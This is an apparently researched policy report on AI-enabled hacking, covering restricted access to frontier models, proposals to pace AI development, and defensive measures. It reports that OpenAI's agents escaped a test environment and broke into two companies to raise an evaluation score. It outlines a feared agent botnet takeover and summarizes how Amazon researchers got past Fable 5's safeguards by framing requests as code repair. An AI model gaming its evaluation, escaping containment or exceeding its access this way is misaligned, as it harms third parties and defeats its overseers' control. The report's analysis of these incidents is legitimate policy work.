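Safeguards can also get in the way during an emergency. When the AI company Hugging Face was investigating a break-in that involved OpenAI's models, safeguards blocked it from using leading American models for the work, so it used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that such cases support open models. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both are right about the organizations they have in mind,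 since Hugging Face had the staff to run an open-weight model during a crisis and very few hospitals do.

### Who decides

For two months after the announcement, organizations lobbied Anthropic for access. A company that sells security tools can lose customers if a competitor has a better model, so decisions about access affect which companies succeed as well as who is safe. Axios notes that selective access also lets AI companies make money from models they consider too risky to sell openly. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Nolan that the most striking thing was how much everyone relied on "a handful of private actors who aren't accountable to the public".

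Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) goes further and argues that restrictions draw money and attention away from patching and stronger infrastructure. It offers little evidence for this, and Glasswing, which paid for a great deal of flaw-finding, would not have existed without the decision to restrict Mythos Preview. But Anthropic offered up to $100 million in model usage and gave only $4 million to open-source security organizations, although a shortage of people to check and repair flaws soon turned out to be the main problem. The paper also accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for the first model of this kind, but warns that such restrictions set a precedent that less scrupulous companies could later use to control who gets access to AI and what answers they receive.

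Anthropic has suggested that an independent body could eventually run projects like Glasswing. That would answer part of Iwry's complaint if the body decided quickly. If it took 60 days to approve a water company, the company would lose 40% of a 150-day lead. Handing the decisions to a government would make them more accountable to that country's voters, but not to people elsewhere. Just Security describes European allies as already unhappy that an American company was making choices that affected their national security, and they are unlikely to prefer that the White House make them.

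### Vetted users who want to attack

Some organizations with a good claim to defensive access also break into other people's computers. The NSA used the flaw later exploited by WannaCry for about five years before telling Microsoft, and a government team that finds a flaw with Mythos would also be tempted to keep it secret and use it. According to Just Security, China and Russia are likely to fear that the United States and its allies will use these models against them while Chinese and Russian companies have no early access for defense. A dishonest employee at a company with access could also misuse it.

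Anthropic bans extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data in every tier, and approval covers only work on an organization's own systems unless the organization gets separate permission. Anthropic also keeps records of members' activity to look for misuse, but organizations that are already exempt from data retention can stay exempt in the program, which makes later investigation harder. Monitoring is also poorly suited to the case that worries other governments most, in which an agency searches widely used software for flaws. The agency's activity looks the same as a defender's until it decides whether to report what it found.

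One remedy would be to require members to report any flaw they find in other people's software within a fixed time. Intelligence agencies would resist this rule, and it would be hard to enforce without records of their work. But a government that keeps these flaws secret is relying on nobody else finding them, which is risky when a comparable open-weight model may be only a few months away.

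## What is the case for slowing AI development on cyber grounds?

If restricted access gives defenders only a few months, one response is to slow down the models themselves. The strongest argument for doing so on cyber grounds has five steps:

1. People find software flaws faster than they remove them.
2. Each stronger model finds and exploits flaws that earlier models could not, so the gap keeps growing.
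3. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can take them back.
4. Defenders are improving, but much of their work takes months or years however good AI gets.
5. If the next model comes later, attackers will face better-protected systems when they get it.

The evidence supports the first three steps fairly well. By November, Anthropic was reporting open-source flaws several times faster than maintainers were known to patch them, and GPT-6 Astra can break into networks that earlier models could not. The first step is weaker for large companies, some of which fix their own code within weeks.

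The fourth step is harder to check. Some improvements are scheduled. Project Zero's disclosure limit will fall to 30 days in January 2028, so flaws should be fixed faster if a model arrives after that than if it arrives next month. But an extra year doesn't automatically make ordinary organizations faster, since Verizon found them getting slower at fixing flaws known to be exploited.

The entrepreneur Steve Blank accepts much of this argument but doesn't call for a slowdown. In *Anthropic Mythos*, he expects water utilities, regional hospitals and school districts to stay unpatched for years. He also claims that whoever adopts AI faster gains an advantage that doubles every four months, so a response that would be good enough today would be eight times too slow in a year and 64 times too slow in two. He offers no measurement for that rate. If it is even roughly right, telling defenders to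 hurry won't be enough, because no hospital can respond eight times faster within a year. But a delay of a few months won't give organizations that need years enough time to patch either.

### What each kind of slowing does to the head start

A delay can give defenders more months to prepare, more months with the new model before attackers have it, or neither. The table uses a crude formula, *N* − *rT*, and invented numbers to estimate how many flaws remain when attackers get an equally good model. It assumes that a new model can find 1,000 flaws that nothing else can find (*N*), that defenders fix 100 a month once they have it (*r*), and that an equally good open-weight model normally follows six months later (*T*). The last column shows the result if defenders use a delay to get faster at fixing flaws.

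| Policy | Defenders get the model | Attackers get an equal one | Flaws left at 100 fixes a month | Flaws left at 150 fixes a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | Month 0 | Month 6 | 400 | – |
| Every developer delays training by three months | Month 3 | Month 9 | 400 | 100 |
| Only the leading developer delays training | Month 3 | Month 6 | 700 | 550 |
| Public release waits, vetted defenders start on time | Month 0 | Month 7 | 300 | – |

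A pause that covers everyone gives attackers the same 400 flaws three months later, unless defenders use the time to get faster. Defenders can't use it to remove the 1,000 flaws, because only the delayed model can find them. The delay still helps people who would have been attacked during those three months.

In this example, a delay by the leading developer alone makes things worse, even if defenders use the time well, because it halves their head start. That doesn't happen if another company gives defenders an equally good model. The example also assumes that developers of open-weight models continue at full speed, but they might slow down if the leader stops, because they would have less to copy. Just Security notes that Chinese companies have caught up with American models partly by distilling them, which means training on their output. The case for the leader slowing down alone depends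 heavily on how much open-weight developers rely on copying, which is hard to tell from outside.

For the same reason, the last row assumes that a delayed public release sets followers back by a month. Delaying release does best at the normal rate of fixing because defenders keep working while the public waits. Its weakness is that most defenders are part of the public and would have to wait too.

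A wait between models instead allows the developer to finish a model and let people use it, but for a set period bars the developer from using it to build the next one. This is attractive on cyber grounds because defenders can immediately use the finished model to find and fix flaws. But the wait only delays the next model and does nothing to stop attacks that use the current one.

### What the AI companies have proposed

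On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The one-sentence letter's signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*.

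The open letter's signatories want the means to slow AI development if it ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The letter doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet, and it doesn't mention hacking. OpenAI's endorsement was just as conditional, saying the need might arise "at some point in the future" (quoted by thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

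The subject had become urgent a week before the letter, however, when OpenAI revealed that its own agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cyber evaluation. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, then said developers might have to pace AI so that society had time to "harden" around its new abilities, which is close to the five-step argument.

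In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further, giving two reasons for slowing down. One is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, faster and faster. The other is the Hugging Face incident. Amodei worries that within six to 12 months, a more capable swarm of misbehaving agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The forecast is a personal judgment, but it makes hacking central to the case for slowing down.

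Slowing development is more useful in this scenario than against criminals because the attacker is a company's own model acting without instructions. A developer can immediately reduce the danger from its own agents by using them less until it can control them, even if its rivals carry on. The extra time would also serve a different purpose. Amodei says calls for a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what they would do with the time. He would now use it mainly for alignment research, which tries to make models do what their developers intend. That research could prevent another Hugging Face incident, but hospitals would still need to update their computers.

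Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of the proposal. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) followed up with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines legislation. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and it would let the government block risky training and releases. Developers would also have to wait, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

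This second essay lists cyberattacks as one risk among several, and the wait is aimed at recursive self-improvement. Any benefit to hospitals or software maintainers would be incidental, though perhaps not small. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used the group's model to estimate the effect. He estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to five months. These are medians from very wide ranges, and they rest on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January and covers every small improvement.

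Nobody knows whether hacking skills would be delayed by the same amount. If they were delayed by two months, and AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months still held, then at any given date models could handle attacks about three-quarters as long as they otherwise could. That would help somewhat, but it wouldn't make a capable attacker harmless.

Anthropic has also taken some steps on its own, which Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, summarizes:

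- It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, though safety and security work can start at once.
- It has put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.
- It has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests.

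News coverage partly confused the last two measures. The headline *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) suggests that a finished model will come out six weeks late. The six weeks apply to pretraining, while the pause in releases lasts until the classifiers are good enough. Of these measures, the release pause responds most directly to concern about misuse, including hacking. The six-week delay may achieve very little by itself. Lifland's model suggests it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime, though he thinks this estimate is slightly low.

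### Who would benefit from the rules

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that powerful companies shape rules to suit themselves. VandeHei and Allen (2026) quote his reasoning in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. He argues that a large lab with one family of models can easily afford the fixed costs of audits and risk assessments, but that these checks would not work for the many small, customized models that businesses now use.

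Amodei's proposal offers a partial answer, because its rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. A startup that adapts a small model for an insurance company should be exempt. But that exemption weakens the cyber case, because attackers could keep using the models the law leaves out. The PaperCut attacker used a DeepSeek model, and GLM-5.3 could break into Firefox. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models that anyone can download and customize. Extending the law to those models would strengthen Sacks's complaint about costs.

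Others object that a company shouldn't decide how fast it develops AI. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that competition pushes companies toward recklessness, but points out that when Amodei proposed slowing the race, Anthropic was winning it and was about to sell shares to the public. A leading company can gain from rules that keep every company in its current position. Investors didn't seem to expect the November measures to hurt Anthropic. Parekh notes that its shares were up about 8% in early trading that day, although prices move for many reasons.

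Other critics want AI development slowed far more. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait almost laughably short. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate a long international slowdown, because he doubts that anyone will know how to control superhuman AI within a year or two. Their main concern is losing control of AI, and people who share it may support a pause even if it does nothing for cybersecurity.

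Neither a company's motives nor its critics' fears tell us whether a delay would reduce hacking. Two recent episodes provide a little evidence.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using two of the strongest AI models, Anthropic's Fable 5, which had just been released to the public, and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the export control directive applied even to the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for all customers. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) says a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive.

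The government had not published the order when Just Security analyzed it in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, and Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The fullest explanation therefore comes from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which says the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

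Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the exploit demonstration, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic benefits if the bypass looks trivial, but Amazon and the government also had the report and could have repeated the test.

The restrictions ended in stages. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to go to a list of approved organizations, according to a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, a decision Lutnick confirmed publicly (Fortune, 2026), and Fable 5 returned the next day after a 19-day absence. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked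 more harmless coding requests. It had also promised the government more access to new models before release.

Joshua Saxe considered the order a disaster. *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity* starts from his claim that defenders were already losing. In his experience, hired testers get into companies' networks alarmingly often, and real attackers can generally do the same when they choose. He doubts that attackers need more exploits, because if a shortage of zero-days had been holding them back, AI should have caused a visible surge in breaches, and he saw none. Defenders have years of neglected work that AI could help with, such as finding badly configured machines. Saxe wants students, hobbyists and junior engineers to have the best models because they will invent many of the tools for that work. He compares the order to earlier fears about Metasploit,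 a toolkit for running exploits that he thinks ended up helping defenders more than attackers.

The absence of a surge is weak evidence about Mythos 5, since the public had never had a Mythos-class model without safeguards and the public version had been out for three days. Saxe's argument about the harm to defenders is stronger, though the interruption was mild. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so members of Glasswing could presumably return to Mythos Preview, and much of the neglected work Saxe describes doesn't need the strongest model.

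The order also changed little for attackers, if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report. Nineteen days is too short for any effect to show up in breach statistics. The episode shows that a government can stop access to a model within hours, and that a poorly targeted order cuts off defenders too. Anthropic complained that the government had not followed a transparent process grounded in technical facts. Amodei's November proposal would let officials block releases, but only through a defined procedure.

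### Telling an attack from a repair

It would be much better to hold back only the skills that attackers want, but the Amazon report shows why this is difficult. According to Anthropic's June statement, the bypass it knew about essentially consisted of asking the model to read a program's code and fix any flaws, which defenders ask models to do every day. To fix a flaw, the model has to find it, and the best way to check the repair is often to write code that triggers the flaw.

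Coding and hacking skills also develop together, because writing reliable software requires understanding what makes it fail. Even GPT-5.5-Cyber was mostly the ordinary model with fewer refusals. A developer that removed every capability useful to attackers would probably have a worse coding assistant and lose customers to competitors that hadn't.

Developers therefore mostly leave the skills in and try to block their misuse. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a "safety margin" around the dangerous ones. A wider margin blocks more attackers but also more defenders. In an invented example where 100 of 10,000 security requests are malicious, a classifier that blocks 95% of those and 10% of the rest would stop 95 requests from attackers and 990 from defenders.

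Most programmers never need a chain of exploits against a whole network, so a classifier can block requests for one without getting in many people's way. Developers can also leave out extra training in finding flaws, which Z.ai gave GLM-5.3. For open-weight models, that choice matters more than safeguards, because users can strip out refusals, but training the model in a skill it never learned takes money and expertise.

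### Why encryption is a different case

Cryptography is one area where developers might be able to hold back one AI skill without holding back others, because attacking encryption is a specialized research topic. It is also the area where defenders most need time.

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that Claude Mythos Preview and one researcher had found on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures. These signatures prove that a message or software update comes from the right sender. HAWK was designed to withstand quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. The attack effectively halved its key strength, and finding it took the model 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage. Each bit of key strength doubles an attacker's work, so cutting a 128-bit scheme to 64 bits, for example, makes it about 18 billion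 billion times easier to break. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic described the attack, PostQuantum.com reported.

The quick ending was possible because nobody was using HAWK yet. Replacing a code already in use takes far longer than patching a program. Microsoft can repair Windows by itself, but encryption works only if both sides use the same method. A bank can't switch off its old method until its customers' phones, its cash machines and its partners all support the new one. Some cards and industrial devices have the method built into their hardware. The replacement also needs years of testing, and HAWK shows that even two years may not be enough.

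SHA-1, a method once widely used in digital signatures, gives an idea of the timescale. Researchers published a serious weakness in it in 2005, and others demonstrated a practical attack in 2017. The US standards institute, NIST, has given federal agencies until the end of 2030 to stop using it.

A new cipher can't protect encrypted messages that someone has already copied. Anyone who recorded them years ago can read them once the old cipher is broken, whereas a software patch at least protects a machine from the day it is installed.

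These differences help explain why the US National Security Agency reacted so strongly this autumn. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes a *New York Times* report that the agency asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop their cryptography research and limit any further work to a small team that coordinates with it. The companies had not broken RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption. But *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government they might plausibly crack encryption with enough computing power. Officials also worried that China might steal the work. The article also claims that the agency had privately "rejected or pulled back" some frontier models, a claim that interstice (2026) highlighted when reposting the article on the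 forum LessWrong.

It is unclear whether all the companies paused. On 5 December, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced no pause. The two companies said they had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

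The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser disagreed with slowing the research (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, December 2026). Goldwasser favors careful disclosure but argues that nobody can assume discoveries of weaknesses will stay inside one country or a few labs. If a foreign intelligence agency finds a weakness first, an American pause only ensures Americans learn about it late.

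Goldwasser's objection seems right for codes that are not yet in wide use. If Anthropic had paused its research before July, HAWK might have become a standard, and replacing it would have taken years instead of a day. The case for delay is stronger for codes that already protect most of the internet, because a published attack could do damage long before anyone finished replacing them. But delay helps only if organizations are switching in the meantime. The NSA issued a public warning and guidance along with its private request, which makes more sense than a secret pause alone.

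Switching to new encryption standards has risks too. On 30 November, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind some of these standards. VandeHei and Allen report that the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but it worried cryptographers enough that they formed an emergency review group. If all research stopped now, organizations that are switching would know less about which standards are safe.

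The National Security Agency is also an awkward choice to oversee this research because it both protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones. Its handling of the Windows flaw later used in the WannaCry attack shows how those jobs can conflict. An outside group of cryptographers with access to the findings could check whether the agency was keeping them secret to allow time for a repair or simply to preserve a useful weapon.

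### When a delay would reduce harm

Much of the damage from hacking would happen even if AI development slowed. Attackers already have capable models, and they still often succeed by exploiting flaws that defenders could have fixed years ago. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of next year's damage would come from existing models and old flaws, and 30% from models that don't exist yet. Even a delay that prevented half of that 30% would reduce the total by only 15%. That is still a lot when the total loss is very large, but delay would be a poor substitute for patching.

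A delay also has to slow the models that attackers would use. If American companies pause for three months, open-weight developers can keep catching up. If the pause lasts longer than the time by which open-weight models trail, the American companies risk losing their lead and any head start they could give defenders. A long pause therefore needs an agreement that includes Chinese developers. A short delay in release needs much less cooperation, because a company can keep control of its own model and still let defenders use it.

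The hardest condition to meet is that defenders use the extra time. Many NHS hospitals didn't use the time they had before WannaCry. Suppose a health service has 600 scanners that nobody can patch and replaces 20 a month. If the next dangerous model arrives six months later than planned, 120 fewer scanners will be exposed when it does. The delay won't protect any of them if the service waits for the first attack before buying replacements.

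A delay is easier to defend if it lasts until a specific goal is met, rather than just until a set date. Anthropic's release pause is supposed to last until the classifiers improve, although the company alone decides when they are good enough. A similar condition for defenders might be that the makers of the most widely used software have fixed the serious flaws the previous model found, and that most users have installed the fixes. Someone would have to pay for that work and publish its progress. The delay would also need a limit, because otherwise a single slow vendor could hold up a model that everyone else needs.

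## What is the case for speeding up AI in defense, and does it require faster AI development?

Delaying the next model does nothing about the models attackers already have. The case for speeding up defense starts from that fact and has four steps:

1. Attackers will get strong hacking models whatever any one developer or government does.
2. They can't use a flaw that defenders have already removed from every machine.
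3. Defenders should therefore get each model first.
4. Many defenders should get it, because a few large companies can't find and fix everything.

The first step was still partly a forecast in June, when the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint warning about AI. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took the warning to mean that the agencies no longer believed anyone could keep these skills from malicious users. GLM-5.3 has since largely confirmed the forecast for skills at the level of Mythos Preview, but not yet for those of the newest closed models.

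Dean Ball's *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate* (2026) gives another reason for the fourth step. Software companies almost always want flaws in their products fixed, but governments sometimes want to keep flaws for spying. Strict state control over models would therefore hand them to the one legitimate actor that can gain from insecure software. Ball also suspects that foreign spies already know some of the flaws AI is finding, in which case fixing them could stop ongoing attacks.

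Others make much the same case with different priorities. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a 2026 strategy from a Washington think tank, recommends that every organization that uses business software strengthen its defenses, ideally within a few months. It also recommends that Congress fund open-source projects, small firms and local utilities. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) proposes "differential access" in *Asymmetry by Design* (Ee, Covino and colleagues, 2025). Developers would promote access to low-risk capabilities, manage access to riskier ones and deny access by default to the most dangerous. Defenders would have priority even at the strictest level.

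Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, applies the idea beyond software in *d/acc* (2025). He proposes speeding up technologies that are better for protection than for attack, from air filters to secure code. He wants them to work without anyone having to trust that "the good guys" are in charge.

### From deploying faster to developing faster

None of these proposals depends on building stronger models sooner. Ball accepts delaying the release of a model like Mythos after training, but only if it finds flaws better than the best open-weight model does, since holding back a weaker one would protect nobody. CSIS supports a 30-day government review before release. Buterin even discusses an emergency measure that would cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies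 renewed their approval every week.

According to CSIS, the Trump administration has declared that maintaining or even raising the pace of AI innovation is essential to beating China. CSIS objects that nobody has substantiated this view and that some large technology companies don't share it.

The crude formula *N* − *rT* shows when faster development would help. As in the earlier example, suppose a new model can find 1,000 flaws, defenders fix 100 a month, and attackers get an equally capable model six months later.

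| Change | Head start | Fixes a month | Flaws left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 100 | 400 |
| Only the leading developer finishes three months sooner | 9 months | 100 | 100 |
| Every developer finishes three months sooner | 6 months | 100 | 400, three months earlier |
| Models arrive as before, defenders fix 50% faster | 6 months | 150 | 100 |

A faster leader helps as much as faster fixing in this example, but only if its rivals don't speed up too. That is doubtful, because Chinese companies have caught up partly by training on American models' output. Faster fixing helps whether or not rivals speed up, and it also helps against flaws found by older models or by people. For defenders who fix only 10 flaws a month, the leader's extra three months would reduce the number of unfixed flaws only from 940 to 910.

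People who argue for faster development also tend to overlook what defenders are short of. Aspen Digital, a policy program of the Aspen Institute, concludes that the limits are now checking findings, maintainers' time and installing patches, rather than discovering flaws. Open-source maintainers already can't keep up with Anthropic's reports, so they would not patch any more flaws if a stronger model doubled the number of reports.

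Defenders could also do more with the models they have. Aspen Digital describes how Niels Provos reproduced findings like those of Mythos Preview with two older Claude models by improving the harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to tools, files and a memory of its work. His result suggests that a company with a mediocre harness could gain a lot without waiting for a new model, although, like AISLE's test of small models, it doesn't show that the older models are equally good at searching from scratch. Saxe likewise says that frontier models are only one ingredient, and that the hard work is turning them into reliable tools.

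### What only a stronger model could do

Blank argues that a one-time improvement in defenses will fail because attackers' tools keep getting better, so investment in defense has to grow as fast as those tools improve. On this view, defenders need stronger models to find the flaws that rivals' stronger models find, and to automate the repairs.

A company that searches its code with Mythos Preview will indeed miss flaws that only a better model can find, so it should get the better model before attackers do. This supports giving defenders access first, but it supports building the model sooner only if a rival is going to build one on its own schedule anyway.

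The point about repairs is more persuasive, because stronger models might help with the work that people have no time for. Suppose maintainers can fix 100 of 1,000 reported flaws, and attackers would use only 50 of the 1,000. If maintainers choose at random, they will fix about five of those 50. If a model could put 40 of the 50 at the top of the list, maintainers would fix all 40 without working any faster. There is some precedent for this. According to Epoch AI's review, Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better than earlier models.

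A general model that gets better at repairing software will probably get better at attacking it too. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, suggest that developers could train models for defensive tasks, such as writing patches, sorting security alerts, listing an organization's machines and responding to break-ins. Nobody knows how well that would separate defensive skills from offensive ones. Writing patches uses many of the same skills as attacking, but keeping an accurate list of a hospital's computers uses far fewer, and it would help defenders find forgotten machines like the one that let attackers into Equifax. Developers could speed up work on such inventory tools with little risk.

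### Paying for repairs

Several programs now try to send maintainers fewer reports and more help. In Patch the Planet, which OpenAI runs with the security firm Trail of Bits, engineers check AI findings before maintainers see them and then work on the patches. OpenAI concedes in *Patch the Planet* that "discovery alone does not protect users". Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reported in June that more than 30 projects had joined and that projects had merged 37 of the program's patches.

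GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, ran a similar pilot with its owner, Microsoft. They reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects, according to *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026). Someone still has to check the findings, but the companies that ran the search do this work, and they have the resources for it.

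Funding maintainers costs little by the standards of the AI industry. GitHub's *Securing the AI software supply chain* (2026) describes a round of funding that gave 67 projects $10,000 each, or $670,000 in total. Doing the same for the 1,000 or so projects that Anthropic had scanned by May would cost about $10 million, a tenth of the value of the free usage that came with Glasswing. But at the $72 an hour used earlier for engineers, $10,000 buys less than four weeks of work. That is enough to set up better security practices, but not to pay someone to handle reports all year. GitHub reports that 99% of the projects finished with its core security features switched on, though switching them on doesn't in itself remove flaws.

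A full-time engineer shared between projects may be a better match for the problem. Alpha-Omega, which funds open-source security, began placing such engineers in May 2026. Its *SEIRs* lists the Linux kernel, Rust and PHP among the communities they serve. Nearly 70% of websites run on PHP, so a shared engineer could matter there. In October, during the week many sites went down, *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source* (Quintin, 2026) made the case for more funding.

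Large companies have also formed a coalition, Akrites, to coordinate repairs. Its members include Amazon's cloud business, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Akrites' *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*. Aspen Digital criticizes most of these efforts for giving maintainers no say in how they are run. That could be a serious mistake, because maintainers know which reports waste their time.

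### Getting the repairs onto machines

Automatic updates work best when one company controls the software from end to end. If all of the PaperCut attacker's victims had used the cloud version, the supplier could have fixed the flaw once for everyone. CSIS expects small firms that move to the cloud to get much the same protection as large corporations, although their connections to the cloud will remain a weak point.

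Industrial equipment is far harder to update. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* cites a survey of 150 organizations in which only 15% patched such equipment at least monthly. Nearly half (48%) said they lacked staff or expertise, and 47% worried about downtime. An AI that writes patches faster would solve neither problem, but one that could reliably test a patch on a copy of the equipment might help with both.

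Installing every update immediately is also risky, because an update may itself contain malicious code. Ee and Kraprayoon describe how attackers slipped such code into LiteLLM, a widely used package for AI software, and stole credentials from people who installed it. Waiting a day or two gives others time to notice a bad update, but it also gives attackers more time to exploit the flaws that good updates fix. For a system open to the internet, the risk of waiting is often greater.

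Hurried repairs can also reveal flaws before users are protected. A project may fix its main code but not the older versions that people still run, a problem Roi Nisimi calls a backport gap. Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, says finding these gaps used to be very hard and is now very easy. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) describes the same danger from other public clues. If an AI repairs ten flaws in an afternoon but the project needs three weeks to update its older versions, attackers have three weeks to study flaws that most users still have.

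Developers should prepare a patch for every supported version before publishing any of the patches. AI will probably be good at adapting a patch to older code, but a project with five supported versions still has to test the patch on all five.

### Code with fewer flaws to find

Repairing flaws one at a time may never be enough. IAPS argues that preventing a flaw during development protects thousands of organizations without asking them to install anything. Ball also doubts that finding and patching flaws is sustainable in the long term.

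One lasting remedy is to rewrite old code in a memory-safe language. Programs in older languages such as C can read or write outside the memory set aside for them, and attackers can use that to take control. The Windows flaw behind WannaCry was a mistake of this kind. A memory-safe language such as Rust prevents most such mistakes, including the ones nobody has found yet. In the crude formula, rewriting the code lowers *N* for every future model, while a patch removes one known flaw.

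IAPS proposes government grants for rewriting important open-source software in memory-safe languages. The proposal has no results yet, and memory safety doesn't prevent other kinds of mistakes. Log4j, a component whose 2021 flaw put millions of systems at risk, was written in Java, a memory-safe language. Rewriting can also add new errors to code that people have been correcting for decades. The most sensible place to start is the code that handles data from strangers, such as code that opens images or reads network messages.

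AI makes rewriting cheaper, but it also writes flawed code. CSIS cites some experts who say that AI introduces new vulnerabilities in more than 10% of its work. What counts as a piece of work is unclear, so the figure is hard to compare with Veracode's much higher one. Even if AI halves the number of flaws per line, programmers who produce four times as many lines will add twice as many flaws. People also have to review all of this code. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports a warning that coding tools are giving more work to maintainers who often lack reliable funding.

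### Proving that code is correct

Formal verification shows that a program behaves properly on every possible input, while a test covers only the inputs somebody tried. Programmers write down exactly what the program must do, produce a mathematical proof that it does so, and have a small checking program confirm each step. The checker works the same way whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, so people don't have to trust the AI, though they do have to read the statement it proved.

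In the translated essay *Vitalik*, Buterin (2026) gives an example from the messaging app Signal. Researchers proved that anyone who could learn something about a conversation's secret key only by eavesdropping could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is infeasible to solve. Such proofs work best when, as here, the goal is much simpler than the code. Buterin considers AI's ability to find flaws a serious but temporary problem, and expects defenders to end up better off than before.

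The essay also describes failures. CompCert, a program that translates C into machine instructions, comes with a proof of correctness, but researchers reported in 2011 that it could produce faulty output. The proof had assumed that another tool would catch numbers too large for the space available. In November 2025, Filippo Valsorda found that an encryption library from the company Cryspen produced different keys on different machines when the keys should have matched. The mistake was in processor-specific code that nobody had finished verifying.

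A proof can also rely on a wrong specification. The essay *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* distinguishes between code that doesn't match its specification and a specification that doesn't match the world, and formal verification deals only with the first. A hospital could prove that its system admits only people with a valid password, and the system would still admit a thief who had stolen one.

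Formal verification has stayed rare because it is expensive, and stronger AI may help defense most by making it cheaper. Ilya Sergey (2026), who studies programming languages, wrote in August that AI lets individual researchers do in weeks what used to take months. His account covers specialists working on their own projects, so we can't use it to estimate the cost of verifying a hospital's records system. Encryption libraries are a more realistic place to start. Ball wants research groups to get funding for this work now and companies to adopt the methods once they are ready.

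### Helping organizations that can't help themselves

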